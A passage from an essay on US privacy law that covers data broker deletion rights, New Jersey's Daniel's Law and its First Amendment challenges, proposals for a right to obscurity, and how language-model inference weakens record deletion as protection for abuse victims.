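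Many brokers also don't fully comply with the law. A check of all 522 registered brokers' privacy policies found that only 9% fully met California's requirements for reporting on privacy requests, and that 43% gave people no way to exercise all their rights. Greisz (2025) concludes from brokers' own figures that disclosure rules alone do too little to help people act on their privacy preferences. Route Fifty's *Why California's data broker registry matters more than its delete button* (2026), by contrast, calls DROP more useful for disclosure than for removal. Sylvain notes in *The One-Stop-Shop Is One Step in the Right Direction* that California has created a strike force to pursue brokers and has already brought cases against some that failed to register.

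### Daniel's Law

In July 2020 a lawyer who had appeared before Judge Esther Salas came to her New Jersey home disguised as a delivery driver. He killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. He had compiled a file on the judge that included her address.

New Jersey passed Daniel's Law that November. Judges, prosecutors, police officers and their families can tell anyone to stop publishing their home address or unlisted phone number, and the recipient has ten business days to comply. They can also have their addresses redacted from many government records. The law covers far fewer people than the Delete Act, but it applies to public information and to publishers of every kind.

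A 2023 amendment set damages of at least $1,000 per violation and let people transfer their claims. Early in 2024, Atlas Data Privacy, which had taken over about 19,000 people's claims, began suing more than 100 businesses. A business that ignored requests from all of these people would owe at least $19 million.

The businesses argued that the law violated the First Amendment. In November 2024 Judge Bartle refused to dismiss the cases in *Atlas Data Privacy v. We Inform*. He treated the law as a privacy protection that did not have to pass strict scrutiny, and interpreted it as punishing only negligent disclosure. The businesses appealed, and in 2025 the federal appeals court asked New Jersey's Supreme Court what degree of fault the law requires. A law that punishes even careful publishers is harder to defend under the First Amendment.

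New Jersey's Supreme Court had already upheld Daniel's Law as applied to the journalist Charles Kratovil in *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025). Kratovil had obtained the police director's address through a public-records request and wanted to publish it to show that the director lived far from the city. The court accepted that this was a matter of public concern but held that the state could forbid him to publish the exact address. He could still name the town, which was enough to make his point. That same year, a federal judge in West Virginia applied strict scrutiny and struck down that state's version of the law.

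### Is selling an address free speech?

The main obstacle to delisting and deletion laws is the US Supreme Court's decisions on publishing true information from public records. Brokers can also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Court struck down Vermont's limits on selling and using pharmacy records for marketing. If information in a database counts as speech, a law that stops brokers from selling it restricts speech based on its content.

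Sharma and colleagues make three replies:

- Selling a report on a private person may not be the kind of speech the First Amendment exists to protect. They compare it to selling a navigation chart, which customers rely on as a product and do not treat as part of a public debate. *Sorrell* makes this the hardest of the three to win.
- Even if it is speech, it could receive the weaker protection that courts give to commercial speech. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court gave less protection to a credit report sent to a few subscribers than to speech on public matters. But that report was false, so the case is weaker support for restricting true information.
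- A law limited to abuse victims should survive even strict scrutiny, because the state has a compelling interest in keeping them alive. They add that fear of exposure keeps some victims from speaking publicly or voting. This is their best reply, and it suggests that the Delete Act, which covers everyone, is more vulnerable than their proposal.

Brokers also object that there is little point in barring them from selling an address that the government itself gives out. Sharma and colleagues answer that the aim is to restore practical obscurity, since requesting an address from an agency takes time and requires knowing which agency to ask. Language models weaken that answer. If software can work out which county offices hold the records and search their websites, restricting brokers achieves less, and a court may be less willing to accept the restriction on speech. Redacting the agency's own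 copy, as New Jersey does, largely avoids the brokers' objection.

Such laws also hinder journalists, police and people looking for lost relatives, all of whom use data brokers. Limiting deletion to a register of abuse victims would preserve more of these uses than allowing it for everyone.

### A right to obscurity

Hartzog and Selinger support the proposed register but want governments to recognise a broader right to obscurity. They base this right on human dignity, arguing that people cannot form relationships, take part in politics or move about freely if others can always find and interpret what they do. Governments would have to avoid unreasonably reducing people's obscurity, stop companies from reducing it unreasonably, and provide systems such as the register to help people keep it.

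They favour a patchwork of laws, including outright bans on the tools they consider most dangerous, such as facial recognition, and do not expect one constitutional right to achieve all this. Their right is more demanding than Surden's structural right because it requires legislatures to protect obscurity, not merely to consider doing so. But a patchwork leaves the hard choices to lawmakers, and dignity alone does not settle whether a newspaper should be able to print a police director's address.

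Hartzog and Selinger's most useful argument is against legal tests based on people's expectations, because those expectations weaken as surveillance becomes familiar. They would instead ask whether a practice foreseeably prevents people from living freely, and the answer would not change just because profiling had become easy and common.

### When the deleted fact can be inferred again

Cofone (2026) argues in *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* that deletion rights target records, when the danger to someone like Ella is that a system can work out where she is. The system relies partly on patterns in other people's data, so it can still do this after everything about her is deleted.

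Suppose a broker deletes a woman's address but keeps her sister's record, which lists a new flat and a second, unnamed adult. The sister has posted that she has family living with her again. A model given the record and the post could infer the woman's new address, though neither contains her name. Even an uncertain inference can be dangerous because, as Cofone points out, an abuser with five possible addresses, one of them correct, can try them all.

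He wants regulators to check both whether a broker has deleted a person's record and whether its system can still reconstruct it. Regulators could test this by having an agent try to locate volunteers from the data the broker still holds. But a broker cannot control what an agent finds elsewhere on the internet, and it would be unfair to hold the broker responsible for those posts and public records.

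Sylvain would act earlier, by restricting what data companies may collect and how they may use it. He objects that even a one-stop register makes each victim ask for protection from an industry-wide problem. Limits on collection would also mostly avoid the free-speech objection. Congress came close to passing such limits in 2022 and 2024, but the bills failed, mainly because of disagreements over overriding state laws, letting people sue, and civil-rights protections.

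### Which measures still add cost?

Removing a link or one copy of a public fact does little to stop a searcher who uses a language model. The model needs some evidence to work from, so removing the underlying information is more effective.

| Measure | How a searcher with a model could get around it | Difficulty it still adds |
|---|---|---|
| Delisting a name | Search for events or places, or search from outside Europe | Low, except for people who only search the name |
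| Deleting a broker's copy of public records | Collect the records again from agencies | Low if they are online, higher if they are only on paper |
| Deleting private purchase or location data | Look for another copy, or infer the facts from posts and relatives' records | High if no other copy is for sale |
| Redacting an address from agency records | Look for older copies or indirect clues | High for a new address, low for an old one |
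| Not collecting the data | Rely on other sources | High, but only for future data |

These ratings are judgments, because none of the deanonymisation experiments tested whether a model can find the home of someone in hiding. Identifying the owner of an account with many posts is a different task. A person who has left the internet leaves a model much less information to use, though her relatives may provide more.

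Raising the price of Ella's address from $5 to $50 would not have stopped a stalker as determined as hers. She needs her current address to be unavailable, or so uncertain that he cannot narrow it to a few places. Redacting records and suppressing those of her relatives therefore help her more than delisting does, and a 90-day wait is dangerous for her.
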